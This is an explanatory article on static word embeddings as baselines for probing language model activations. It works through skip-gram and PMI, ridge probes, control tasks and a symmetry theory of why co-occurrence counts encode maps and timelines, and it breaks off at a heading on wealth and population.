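# Static word embeddings as baselines for probing what language models know

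## Word vectors, language models and probes

A static word embedding assigns each word in a vocabulary one fixed list of numbers, its vector, computed once from a large body of text. Google researchers published Word2Vec, the best-known method for making these embeddings, in 2013. The vector for "Paris" is the same in every sentence. Modern language models instead compute a new vector for each word from the text around it. Researchers often study what these models have learned by training a simple predictor, called a probe, to recover some fact from those vectors, such as where a city lies or when a person died. When the probe succeeds, they tend to conclude that the model represents geography or history.

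Static vectors do well on the same tests. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated one well-known study with about 40,000 places and 37,500 historical figures. Averages of ordinary word vectors accounted for roughly half of the variation in latitude, longitude and year of death. A descendant of Word2Vec with one vector per Wikipedia article accounted for 80% of the variation in year of death for the figures it covers, compared with 82% for the language model Llama-2-7B. Llama-2 did clearly better on places. Still, a method that cannot process sentences comes close enough to raise doubts about what the probe's success shows.

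### How a word gets its vector

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced Word2Vec in two variants. One predicts a word from its neighbours. The other, skip-gram, uses a single word to predict each word within a few places before and after it. Skip-gram is more relevant here because several later methods extend it.

Every word has two vectors in skip-gram, one for when it is the given word and one for when it is somebody else's neighbour. The dot product of the two (multiply them number by number and add up) measures how strongly one word predicts the other. Turning dot products into proper probabilities would mean computing one for every word in the vocabulary, often hundreds of thousands or millions, at each prediction. A follow-up by Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), *Distributed Representations of Words and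 Phrases and their Compositionality*, avoids this with negative sampling. For each pair of neighbours in the text, the program draws k random words and adjusts the vectors to tell the real neighbour from the random ones. It maximises

log σ(u·v) + log σ(−n₁·v) + … + log σ(−nₖ·v)

where v is the vector of the given word, u that of its real neighbour, n₁ to nₖ those of the random words, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose "France" turns up near "Paris" and their dot product is 0, so that σ gives 0.5. Training pushes the product up; at 2, σ gives 0.88. If the random draw is "turnip", training pushes that product down. Two to five random words per real pair are enough on a large corpus. The program also skips many occurrences of very common words, since "the" appears near everything and so says little about France.

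Words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors, because their vectors have to produce high dot products with the same set of words. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a vector whose nearest word is "Paris", even though nobody supplies any information about countries or capitals. Training is fast enough that Mikolov and colleagues could train on more than 100 billion words in a day on one machine.

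GloVe, by Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), counts how often each pair of words occurs close together in the whole corpus, then fits the vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, matches the logarithm of their count. fastText, described in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016), keeps skip-gram but builds a word's vector by adding vectors for the word itself and for its fragments of three to six characters, so it can also produce vectors for words absent from the training text. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lists the three-character fragments of "where" as `<wh`, `whe`, `her`, `ere` and `re>`, with angle brackets marking the word's edges.

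### How a language model builds activations

A contextual model such as BERT or Llama-2 first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table. The entry is the token's input embedding, or layer 0, and is as fixed as a Word2Vec vector. A stack of layers then revises the token's vector. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) writes each step as zⁱ⁺¹ = zⁱ + fⁱ(zⁱ), so the activation at the next layer is the current activation plus an update. To produce the update, attention brings in information from other positions in the text (only earlier ones in Llama-2, both directions in BERT), and a small network called an MLP then transforms each position separately. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token.

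Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, show how attention and the MLP process artificially split words. Llama-2-7B reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or", but does badly with "error" from "err" and "or". Both words end in the same piece, with the same input embedding, so any difference at that position must arrive through attention. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at the last piece from successful runs into failed ones (activation patching). Doing this at a single early layer closed 53% of the gap to the successful word's normal vector. For pairs that shared their first piece instead, copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap and copying the MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the local one.

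In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), the activation at a word's last token could usually be decoded as the whole word after three to five layers. Some words needed as many as 15 layers, and 23% of words with several tokens could not be decoded this way at any layer.

### One vector for a whole name

A probe needs one vector per item, but most names of people and places have more than one word. With static embeddings, the usual solution is to average the word vectors, which discards word order. The vector for "Los Angeles", for example, is the midpoint between the vectors for "Los" and "Angeles". Word2Vec's released vocabulary contains some phrases, such as "New_York", as single entries, but Barenholtz found that using them instead of averages made almost no difference to the scores.

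A worse problem with averaging is that two people with the same name get the same vector. Entity vectors avoid this. *Wikipedia2Vec* (Yamada, Asai and colleagues, 2018) gives each Wikipedia article its own vector and trains it, as in skip-gram, to predict both the words around hyperlinks to the article and the other articles it shares links with. The vector is still static, but anyone who uses it has already identified which person or place the name refers to, whereas a language model has to infer this from the name.

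For a language model like Llama-2, researchers usually probe the activation at the name's last token, the only token in the name that can attend to all the others. At layer 0 no attention has happened yet, so this activation represents only the last token and misses the rest of any name split into several. Barenholtz reports that the tokenizer of Pythia-2.8B, another open model, splits 97% of the names this way. Averaging the input embeddings of all the name's tokens better represents what the model starts from.

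### How a probe works

The study that Barenholtz repeated, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, follows the standard procedure:

1. Collect items with known labels, for example 39,585 place names with their latitudes and longitudes.
2. Turn each name into a vector. Stack the vectors into a table A, one row per place, and the labels into a table Y.
3. Set some of the places aside as a test set.
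4. On the remaining places, find weights W that turn vectors into coordinates.
5. Apply the weights to the test places and score the predictions.

The fitting method is ridge regression, which chooses W to minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

and has the exact solution W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, where I is the identity matrix. The first term is the squared prediction error and the second penalises large weights. Take vectors of just one number, with two training items at 1 and 2 and labels 2 and 4. With λ = 0 the weight is 10/5 = 2, a perfect fit. With λ = 5 it shrinks to 10/10 = 1. Deliberately fitting the training items less well may seem odd, but with thousands of weights a probe can otherwise fit accidents of the training set. Gurnee and Tegmark choose λ by cross-validation, which means testing candidate values on training items left out of the fit.

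The static baseline replaces table A and keeps everything else the same. The comparison is still not quite even, because the probe has far more weights when its input is a 4,096-number activation than when it is a 300-number word vector. Barenholtz therefore also runs the probe on activations compressed to 300 numbers.

For numeric targets the usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain:

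R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

Suppose a probe predicts the years in which three people died, and the correct answers are 1600, 1700 and 1800. The mean is 1700, and the squared distances from it add up to 20,000. Predictions of 1650, 1700 and 1750 have squared errors adding up to 5,000, so R² is 0.75. Predicting 1700 every time gives an R² of 0. Predictions of 1800, 1700 and 1600 have squared errors adding up to 80,000, which gives an R² of −3, so a probe can do much worse than always predicting the mean. This happens in practice, particularly when the test items come from a region or period missing from the training set.

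Yes-or-no properties, such as whether a sentence describes pain, allow an even simpler probe. The average vector of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones gives a direction, and each new item's score is how far its vector points in that direction. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.2, the positive scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for chance.

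A good score on either measure means that a linear rule can recover the property from the vectors, but Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the model itself may not use that property.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe is itself a trained model, so some of its accuracy may come from its own learning rather than from the representations being probed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect by probing ELMo, an early contextual model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags contain no grammatical information, so the probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

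| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are indistinguishable in accuracy, but the neural one can memorise nearly everything it is given, which is a large part of the case for linear probes. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy (96.6) than the first but higher selectivity (31.4), and Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer benefited from making word identity easier to read.

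Numeric targets have no tags to assign, so Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, shuffle the labels among the items and report the share of the control task's error that the real probe removes. A control can also target one specific shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation will succeed. Activations from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. To rule out this explanation, the control shuffles labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes still beat it by 0.284 in AUC on average for LLaMA 3.1 8B.

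Control scores also need careful interpretation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method with 74.48% accuracy on random tags, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper suggests that the activations themselves may carry information that helps with the control task, and word identity is an obvious candidate.

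### What a static baseline adds

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks, "Is that a high/low number?" It is impossible to tell from the score alone. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, trained a probe on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to identify which of ten emotions a short description conveys. It was right on 63.6% of held-out items, far above the 10% expected from guessing but only nine points above the 54.6% reached by a classifier given just word counts, weighted towards distinctive words.

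A control task checks whether a probe could have succeeded by memorising, but it does not show whether the property was already in the words before the language model did any processing. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That seems right, but it can be just as true of a static vector. If a probe on word vectors predicts half the variance in latitude for places outside its training set, shuffling the labels will destroy that ability, and the vectors will easily pass the control.

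A static baseline is used to estimate how much of a probed property is available without any context and how much the language model adds. Other baselines, such as an untrained network or the model's own layer 0, measure somewhat different things. Static vectors give a lower bound on what is available without context. Each word has a single vector pooled over all its uses, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit", and a richer record of word associations would probably do better.

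The second question is harder, and subtracting one score from the other answers it only roughly. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, describe a representation that encodes parts of speech only where the word alone does not determine them. It would score below the static baseline because most words are unambiguous, even though everything it encodes would be missing from that baseline. The difference in scores also has several causes. Llama-2 and GloVe differ in amount of training text, training objective and vector length as well as in their use of context, and Barenholtz accepts that the comparison cannot separate these.

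## Why co-occurrence counts contain maps and timelines

Word2Vec and GloVe learn their vectors entirely from how often words appear near one another, without being given coordinates or dates. If a probe can predict the latitude of Lyon from the vector for "Lyon", those counts must have contained the information. The basic explanation is that nearby places, and years close in time, appear together in text more often than distant ones. Compressing a huge table of these counts into short vectors turns that closeness into something like a position on a map.

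### From counts to pointwise mutual information

Raw counts mostly reflect how common each word is. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the count of a pair with the count that chance predicts:

PMI(i, j) = log [ Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ) ]

Here Pᵢⱼ is the share of all neighbouring pairs that consist of words i and j, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the shares that the two words have on their own. Take an invented corpus with 100 pairs of a city and a neighbouring word:

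| | "Seine" | "sushi" | "station" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 16 | 4 | 30 | 50 |
| "Tokyo" | 4 | 16 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 60 | 100 |

"Paris" appears in half of the pairs and "Seine" in a fifth, so we would expect 10 pairs of the two by chance. The corpus has 16, so their PMI is log 1.6 = 0.47 (with natural logarithms). For "Paris" and "sushi" it is log 0.4 = −0.92. "Station" is the most frequent neighbour of "Paris", but its 30 pairs with "Paris" are exactly as many as we would expect by chance, so the PMI is 0 and the word doesn't help distinguish the cities.

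Word2Vec's training never mentions PMI, but Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that skip-gram with negative sampling aims at it anyway. Consider one pair of words and let x be the dot product of their vectors. With k random words per real pair, this one pair contributes

(observed count) · log σ(x) + k · (count expected by chance) · log σ(−x)

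to the total that training maximises. At the maximum, the upward push on x from real occurrences balances the downward push from random draws:

(observed count) · σ(−x) = k · (count expected by chance) · σ(x)

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, the best dot product for a pair is x = log(observed/expected) − log k, which is PMI − log k, where k is the number of random words per real pair. For "Paris" and "Seine" it is 0.47 when k = 1 and 0.47 − 1.61 = −1.14 when k = 5. Because log k is the same for every pair, multiplying Word2Vec's word vectors by its neighbour vectors gives a table of PMI values shifted by a constant. Word2Vec therefore factorises this table without ever building it.

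This argument holds only if the vectors are long enough for every dot product to reach its best value independently of the others, and real vectors are much too short. Levy and Goldberg trained vectors on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. With five random words per pair, the training objective ended about 39% away from its optimum with 100 numbers per word, and still about 7% away with 1,000.

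### What is left after compression

If the vectors cannot reproduce the whole table, it matters a great deal which parts they keep. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked this out for a close approximation of Word2Vec. They replaced the training objective with a polynomial that matches it when dot products are small, gave each word one vector instead of two, and chose a convenient weighting of word pairs. The table that training then tries to reproduce is

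M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½ (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

or the gap between the observed and the expected share, divided by the average of the two. For "Paris" and "Seine" this is (0.16 − 0.10)/0.13 = 0.46, almost the same as the PMI of 0.47. The two measures part ways for pairs that never occur together, where PMI is minus infinity and M* is −2.

M* is symmetric, so it splits into a sum of simpler patterns. Each pattern is an eigenvector, a list with one number per word that keeps its proportions when you multiply it by the table: every number in it grows or shrinks by the same factor, the eigenvalue. Patterns with large eigenvalues account for most of the table. Karkada and colleagues proved that a model with d numbers per word ends up with the d patterns whose eigenvalues are largest. The vector for word i is

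wᵢ = (√λ₁ φ₁(i), √λ₂ φ₂(i), …, √λ_d φ_d(i))

up to a rotation, where φ₁(i) is the word's entry in the first pattern and λ₁ is that pattern's eigenvalue. Training picks up the patterns one at a time, strongest first, and a pattern with half the eigenvalue takes roughly twice as long to appear. On Wikipedia the first three had to do with people's names, government and geography.

Since the proof covers an approximation, Karkada and colleagues also compared the results with Word2Vec itself, using 10,000 words and 200 numbers per word. On analogies such as Paris to France and Tokyo to Japan, Word2Vec scored 68.0% and a direct factorisation of M* scored 66.3%. Directly factorising PMI scored only 8.4%, or 50.6% with negative values set to zero, because a least-squares fit to PMI mostly fits the very negative entries for pairs that almost never co-occur. M* looks like a good stand-in for Word2Vec,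 though the comparison did not include GloVe.

### Five towns on a road

To explain the maps, we now need to find the strongest patterns, or top eigenvectors, of a table of scores between places. A small example shows most of the answer. Suppose five towns, A to E, lie one step apart along a road, and the score in M* for any two towns halves with each step between them.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
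| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| E | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, 2.26, is about (0.69, 0.92, 1, 0.92, 0.69). It separates the middle of the road from the ends but gives A and E the same value, so it doesn't distinguish one end from the other.

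The second is about (1, 0.78, 0, −0.78, −1). To check, multiply it by the table:

- Row A: 1 + 0.5 × 0.78 + 0 − 0.125 × 0.78 − 0.0625 = 1.23
- Row B: 0.5 + 0.78 + 0 − 0.25 × 0.78 − 0.125 = 0.96
- Row C: 0.25 + 0.39 + 0 − 0.39 − 0.25 = 0

Rows D and E have the same values as B and A, respectively, with the signs reversed. Every entry is 1.23 times its previous value (0.96 is 1.23 × 0.78), so this is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.23.

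Its entries already put the towns in the right order. Now fit a probe with this one number per town as its input. Measure positions from the middle of the road, so that the correct answers are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. The best weight is

(1×2 + 0.78×1 + 0 + 0.78×1 + 1×2) / (1 + 0.61 + 0 + 0.61 + 1) = 5.56/3.22 = 1.73

which gives predictions of 1.73, 1.35, 0, −1.35 and −1.73. The squared errors add up to 0.39 and the squared distances from the mean to 10, so R² = 1 − 0.039 = 0.96. The probe squeezes the ends of the road a little but is otherwise close.

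The numbers 1 and 0.78 are in the same proportion as the sines of 100° and 50°, so the second eigenvector is a segment of a sine wave, which is nearly straight around its middle. The fourth eigenvector, (0.78, −1, 0, 1, −0.78), is a higher-frequency wave with exactly the same shape as the remaining errors, so a probe that uses both eigenvectors places every town exactly. The table was built only from the rule that closer towns have higher scores, without any coordinates.

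### The general result

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, developed this into a general theory. Its central assumption is

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ · C(distance between i and j)

for some function C. In words, once you allow for how common two words are, how often they co-occur depends only on how far apart they are in time or space. January and February should have the same score as April and May. The paper's name for this is translation symmetry, because sliding every word along by the same amount leaves the table of scores as it was.

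The symmetry produces waves. If moving every month forward by one leaves the table the same, then moving an eigenvector forward by one must give another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Sines and cosines meet this requirement because a shifted sine wave is always a mixture of a sine and a cosine of the same frequency. So for words evenly spaced around a cycle, the components of the embedding come in pairs, cos(kx) and sin(kx), where x is the word's position on the cycle. The first pair goes round once a year, which puts the months on a circle, and the second pair goes round twice.

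How large each wave is depends on C. In the Wikipedia data the scores for months and years fall off roughly exponentially with distance, as exp(−distance/σ), and for that case the theory gives the amplitude of a wave with frequency k as

a = √[2σ / (1 + σ²k²)]

Slow waves are the largest, so short vectors keep them. Unlike a calendar, a timeline has two ends, so its components are still sines and cosines, but their frequencies are no longer whole multiples of one another. Plotted against each other, the first two components trace an open, bent curve. On a map, the waves run in two directions.

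A linear probe can rebuild a coordinate from these waves in the same way that it rebuilt positions along the road. Each further wave adds finer detail, and the remaining error comes from the fast waves that the vectors lack. With r components, the best linear probe leaves an error of at most

ε² ≤ (6/π²) / [(r/V)^(1/D) − √D/2]

as a share of the variance, so its R² is at least 1 minus this. D is the number of dimensions, 1 for time and 2 for a map, and V is 2 for a line and π for a plane. When r is large the bound shrinks as r^(−1/D). Halving it takes twice as many components for a timeline but four times as many for a map. With 20 components the bound guarantees an R² of 0.94 for time and 0.67 for a map. With 300, a common length for word vectors, the guarantee for a map rises to 0.93, although in practice those 300 numbers have to hold a great deal besides geography.

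The bound applies to a large number of evenly spaced points on a cycle or a grid that wraps around, and it concerns the best possible fit to all of those points. Karkada and colleagues tested it on the years from 1900 to 2020, fitting a probe to 60 of them and evaluating it on the rest. As they added components, the error on the 60 training years fell at about the predicted rate. The error on the other years rose sharply when the number of components reached 60, because the probe could then fit its training years perfectly. A ridge penalty removed this spike.

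### Months, years and states in real text

To test whether real text has the symmetry, Karkada and colleagues computed M* for the 25,000 most frequent words in a 2.72-billion-word sample of English Wikipedia. They factorised M* directly to get the embeddings instead of running Word2Vec.

The months formed a ring in calendar order. The axes were chosen without "May" because the word has another meaning. The years from 1700 to 2020 lay along the predicted open curve, and the further components were waves of increasing frequency, also as predicted. The curve has kinks around the two world wars because Wikipedia contains so many articles about wartime events that those years co-occur in ways that depend on more than the gap between them.

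In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026), Storan, Tolias and Miolane measured how well the symmetry holds for months. Using a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words, they replaced the score of each pair of months with the average for all pairs the same distance apart. These averages accounted for 87% of the variance in the individual scores, so the assumption is a good approximation for months.

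The formulas do not apply to the 48 contiguous US states, because the states do not sit on a regular grid. Karkada and colleagues instead invented a table in which the score falls exponentially with the distance between the centres of two states, and computed its eigenvectors numerically. The strongest eigenvectors vary slowly across the country, and similar patterns appeared in the Wikipedia embeddings. This is weaker evidence than the results for months and years, because they chose the invented table's two parameters by eye and compared the maps only by looking at them side by side. The real tables also contain structure unrelated to distance.

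They found much the same shapes in two neural models from Google. In Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion parameters, they found them for months, years and states. In EmbeddingGemma, which turns a whole text into a single vector, they found them for states. For Gemma 2, they used short prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and took the activation at the last token. The way Gemma splits text into tokens affected the results in two ways. It processes years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations. The strongest pattern among the states separated names with two tokens, such as West Virginia, from the others, and they dropped that pattern before the comparison.

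### Deleting every link between the months

The circle of months appears even when the months' scores with one another are removed. Karkada and colleagues set all of those scores to zero, as if any two months co-occurred exactly as often as chance predicts, and then computed embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word from the edited table. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their new vectors were close to the original scores.

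Their explanation is that a great many other words carry the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and for "beach" it is the other way round. Suppose the time of year t makes each word more or less likely:

P(i given t) = Pᵢ · [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where tᵢ is the season in which word i peaks and g is largest at zero. If words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives

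Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ · [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

for a function K that depends only on g. So the assumption that co-occurrence depends on distance alone now follows from something more basic, a hidden variable that affects many words at once. It also explains why the deletion does so little. The eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion changes only 12 × 12 = 144 entries.

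For example, suppose each of the five towns has a local dish. The scores between towns and dishes, and between one dish and another, follow the same halving rule, starting at 1 for a town and its own dish, but every score between two towns is zero. In this new table of ten words, the second-strongest eigenvector has the same entries for the towns as before, (1, 0.78, 0, −0.78, −1), and 1.62 times those numbers for the dishes. A probe on the towns still has an R² of 0.96. Two towns now have similar vectors because they have similar scores with the same dishes.

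Compression is part of the explanation. In the theory's idealised case, vectors long enough to reproduce the table exactly would also reproduce its zeros. Shorter vectors can keep only the strongest patterns, which come from the seasonal vocabulary as a whole.

A further experiment supports this account. Karkada and colleagues made a small table from the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with no links between the months, and the months still formed a circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months lost their order. Larger sets of seasonal words gave better reconstructions, with the error falling as one over the square root of the number of words. Words drawn at random from the vocabulary also helped, but less. The seasonal words were likely to work well because the researchers had selected them for their strong associations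 with particular months. I would put more weight on the result for the full vocabulary, which didn't depend on such a selection.

The experiment also edited only the table of counts, not the text, so sentences that mention two months still contributed all their other word pairs. Deleting whole sentences would be a stricter test. Karkada and colleagues cite a 2020 study of analogies that removed every sentence containing both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen", and the analogies still worked.

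### How well the assumptions hold

Real places are not evenly spaced, which makes the probe somewhat less accurate. Suppose town E lies four steps beyond D instead of one, so that their score is 1/16. The second eigenvector alone now gives an R² of 0.83, down from 0.96, and the fitted probe puts D and E little more than one step apart. Once two places hardly ever co-occur, moving them further apart barely changes the counts, so the probe puts remote places too close to everything else. More components would help, but counts would still contain little information about long distances.

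Years may also be unevenly spaced. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) reports hints that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, places the years of the twentieth century on a logarithmic scale, with larger distances between recent years. If so, the ten years after 1910 would span a shorter distance than the ten years after 1990, whereas translation symmetry requires the two distances to be equal. The years would stay in order, but a linear probe would need several components to recover an even scale.

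The propositions also assume that the vectors are long enough to capture the whole table and that M* has no negative eigenvalues. Neither is true of real embeddings. On Wikipedia, about as many eigenvalues are negative as positive. Karkada and colleagues give a version of the theory that allows for this. They report that their simpler formulas still predict the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but usually get the absolute sizes wrong. This error matters little for probing because a probe can rescale its inputs. Short vectors may even help. In the comparison of US states, low-dimensional word embeddings reflected geography more faithfully, presumably because they left out more of the noise.

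The assumption that only distance matters is harder to defend. Two cities may also co-occur because they share a language, an industry or a football league. Karkada and colleagues analyse a model in which season combines with yes-or-no attributes such as singular or plural, and show that the seasonal waves keep separate directions. But their model treats the attributes as independent of the season, and since language and latitude are not independent, the directions could easily mix for real places.

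Places also belong to countries, which belong to continents, and this kind of hierarchy produces a different pattern in co-occurrence counts. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) studied "is-a" relations, such as an owl being a bird and a bird being an animal. They found that co-occurrence scores fall roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in the hierarchy, and proved that, as a result, the strongest eigenvectors separate the broadest branches first. In their example of living things, one component separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this pattern both in embeddings built from word counts and in the output vectors of the language model Gemma 2B.

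If place names behave in the same way, a probe could predict latitude fairly well from components that only separate continents and countries, without any information about where a town lies within its country. We can't tell from a high R² alone whether the probe is using such components or the smooth waves that the symmetry theory predicts.

The proofs all concern static word embeddings, and the case for extending them to language models rests on finding similar shapes in those models. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, argue that co-occurrence alone cannot fully explain the geometry in language models, because each layer changes it. They measured the average attention from each token to each other token over a corpus. Starting from the input embeddings, they used these averages and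 the model's own MLPs to predict how a token's average activation changes from layer to layer. This worked for models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B, but the predictions were worse when they used co-occurrence instead of average attention.

However, the same paper gives reasons to expect a resemblance. Average attention correlates strongly with co-occurrence. Early in training, Adler and colleagues could replace every attention head in three sizes of Pythia with its average behaviour without making the model's predictions worse. The original models and their averaged versions diverged around the time the originals began to pick up repeated patterns within a prompt. Language models seem to rely on something close to corpus averages at first and learn to use context later.

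### Chords and stars

In October 2026 Storan and colleagues extended the theory from shifts along a calendar or a map to any symmetry group, a set of rearrangements that you can combine and undo. If none of the rearrangements changes M*, the group determines the possible shapes of the embedding's components. These shapes come from the group's irreducible representations, the basic building blocks of its actions. For the twelve shifts of the calendar, the building blocks are sines and cosines. The text determines only how large each component is, and therefore which ones remain after compression.

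In their first new case, music, they treated the chords in 371 Bach chorales as words and looked at the 24 major and minor triads. The relevant symmetry consists of transposing all chords by the same interval and inverting them, which exchanges major and minor. Averaging the scores that should be equal under this symmetry still accounted for 82% of the variance, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came near that figure. The two strongest components arranged the chords in the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction.

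The second case is the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had reported earlier in 2026 that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere when the prompt is about closeness in the sky. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the theory predicts this sphere, followed by spherical harmonics, the equivalent of faster waves on a sphere's surface. Storan and colleagues found these harmonics in the expected order in five of the seven models. In Mistral Large 2, one of the five, the angle between two objects accounted for about half of the variance in how similar their activations were.

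They then looked for the same structure in text. In the 17 million words of Wikipedia that had worked well for the months of the year, the correlation between co-occurrence scores and closeness in the sky was 0.01. The names of stars and constellations mostly appeared there in other senses. In four old guides to stargazing, totaling only 131,000 words, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.45. Embeddings made from the guides placed the objects on the sphere with an average cosine similarity of 0.55 to their true positions, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions and 0.92 for Mistral.

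The researchers chose these four guides from 24 astronomy books because their scores correlated with true positions, which makes success more likely. They also simulated larger collections with the same statistics and estimated that 32 to 64 times as much text would be enough to match Mistral. That is a modest amount of stargazing text for a large model's training data. A static baseline trained on general text could therefore fail completely at predicting positions in the sky, and the gap between it and Mistral would reflect the choice of corpus more than the need for context.

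## What has been read from static vectors alone

Researchers recovered rough maps from word counts several years before Word2Vec existed. Later studies fitted probes to known answers, placed cities much more accurately, and then predicted wealth, population, danger and many other attributes.

### Maps from newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, used latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older kind of static embedding. LSA counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses the resulting table, here to 300 numbers per word. They applied it to samples of three to five million words from three American newspapers and measured how similar the vectors were for each pair of 50 large US cities. A standard scaling procedure then placed cities with similar vectors close together on a flat map.

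This procedure uses no coordinates, but its map still correlated with the real one, at 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. The highest correlation accounts for little more than a quarter of the variance. The average guesses of 28 students in Memphis were far better. They correlated at 0.81 for longitude and 0.83 for latitude, compared with 0.61 and 0.32 for the *Wall Street Journal*.

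Newspaper articles often open with the name of a city and its state, which might have produced the whole effect. So Louwerse and Zwaan also counted how often the city names occurred within five words of each other in a trillion words of web text, and got a correlation of 0.32. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) reports that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of the fictional Middle-earth.

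Recchia and Louwerse (2014), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, raised the average for the three newspapers to 0.66 by leaving out short articles, although they picked the cut-off that scored best. They got a larger improvement by using 1,283 other US places with known coordinates. For each of the 50 cities, they found the places with the highest PMI and averaged their positions. The correlation rose to between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on how many places they averaged. This version also used far more text, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the known locations.

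Gatti et al. (2022) point out in *Spatial representations without spatial computations* that the 2009 method cannot distinguish north from south, or latitude from longitude. More text would not solve this problem, but a probe learns these distinctions from the known locations in its training examples.

### How far off the cities are

Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, fitted a ridge probe to 124 cities around the world and tested it on 316 others. The probe predicted a point on a globe, so they could measure its errors in kilometres. They also checked how many of each city's ten nearest neighbours on the predicted map were right.

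| Vectors (300 numbers per word) | Mean error | Correct neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| LSA | 1,437 km | 42% |
| fastText | 1,686 km | 34% |
| Skip-gram, five-word window | 1,985 km | 27% |
| GloVe, 840 billion words | 2,044 km | 26% |
| GloVe, 6 billion words | 2,604 km | 22% |
| Random numbers | 10,040 km | 3% |

LSA's median error was 1,159 km, roughly the distance from Paris to Rome, which is close enough to identify the right part of a continent but often not the right country. Most of the embeddings placed about nine cities in ten within 2,500 km of their true position, and the rest were much further off. Konkol and colleagues traced the extreme errors mainly to cities that share a name with someone more famous, such as Kobe (Kobe Bryant) and Bismarck (Otto von Bismarck), even though they had tried to remove ambiguous names. How often a city appeared in Wikipedia had no clear relation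 to its error.

The worst static vectors in the table have nearly twice the error of the best. The oldest method did best, perhaps because it uses word counts from whole documents instead of only a few words on either side. The smaller GloVe model, a common baseline, did worst, so a study that uses it may underestimate how much geographic information is available without context.

### Wealth and population

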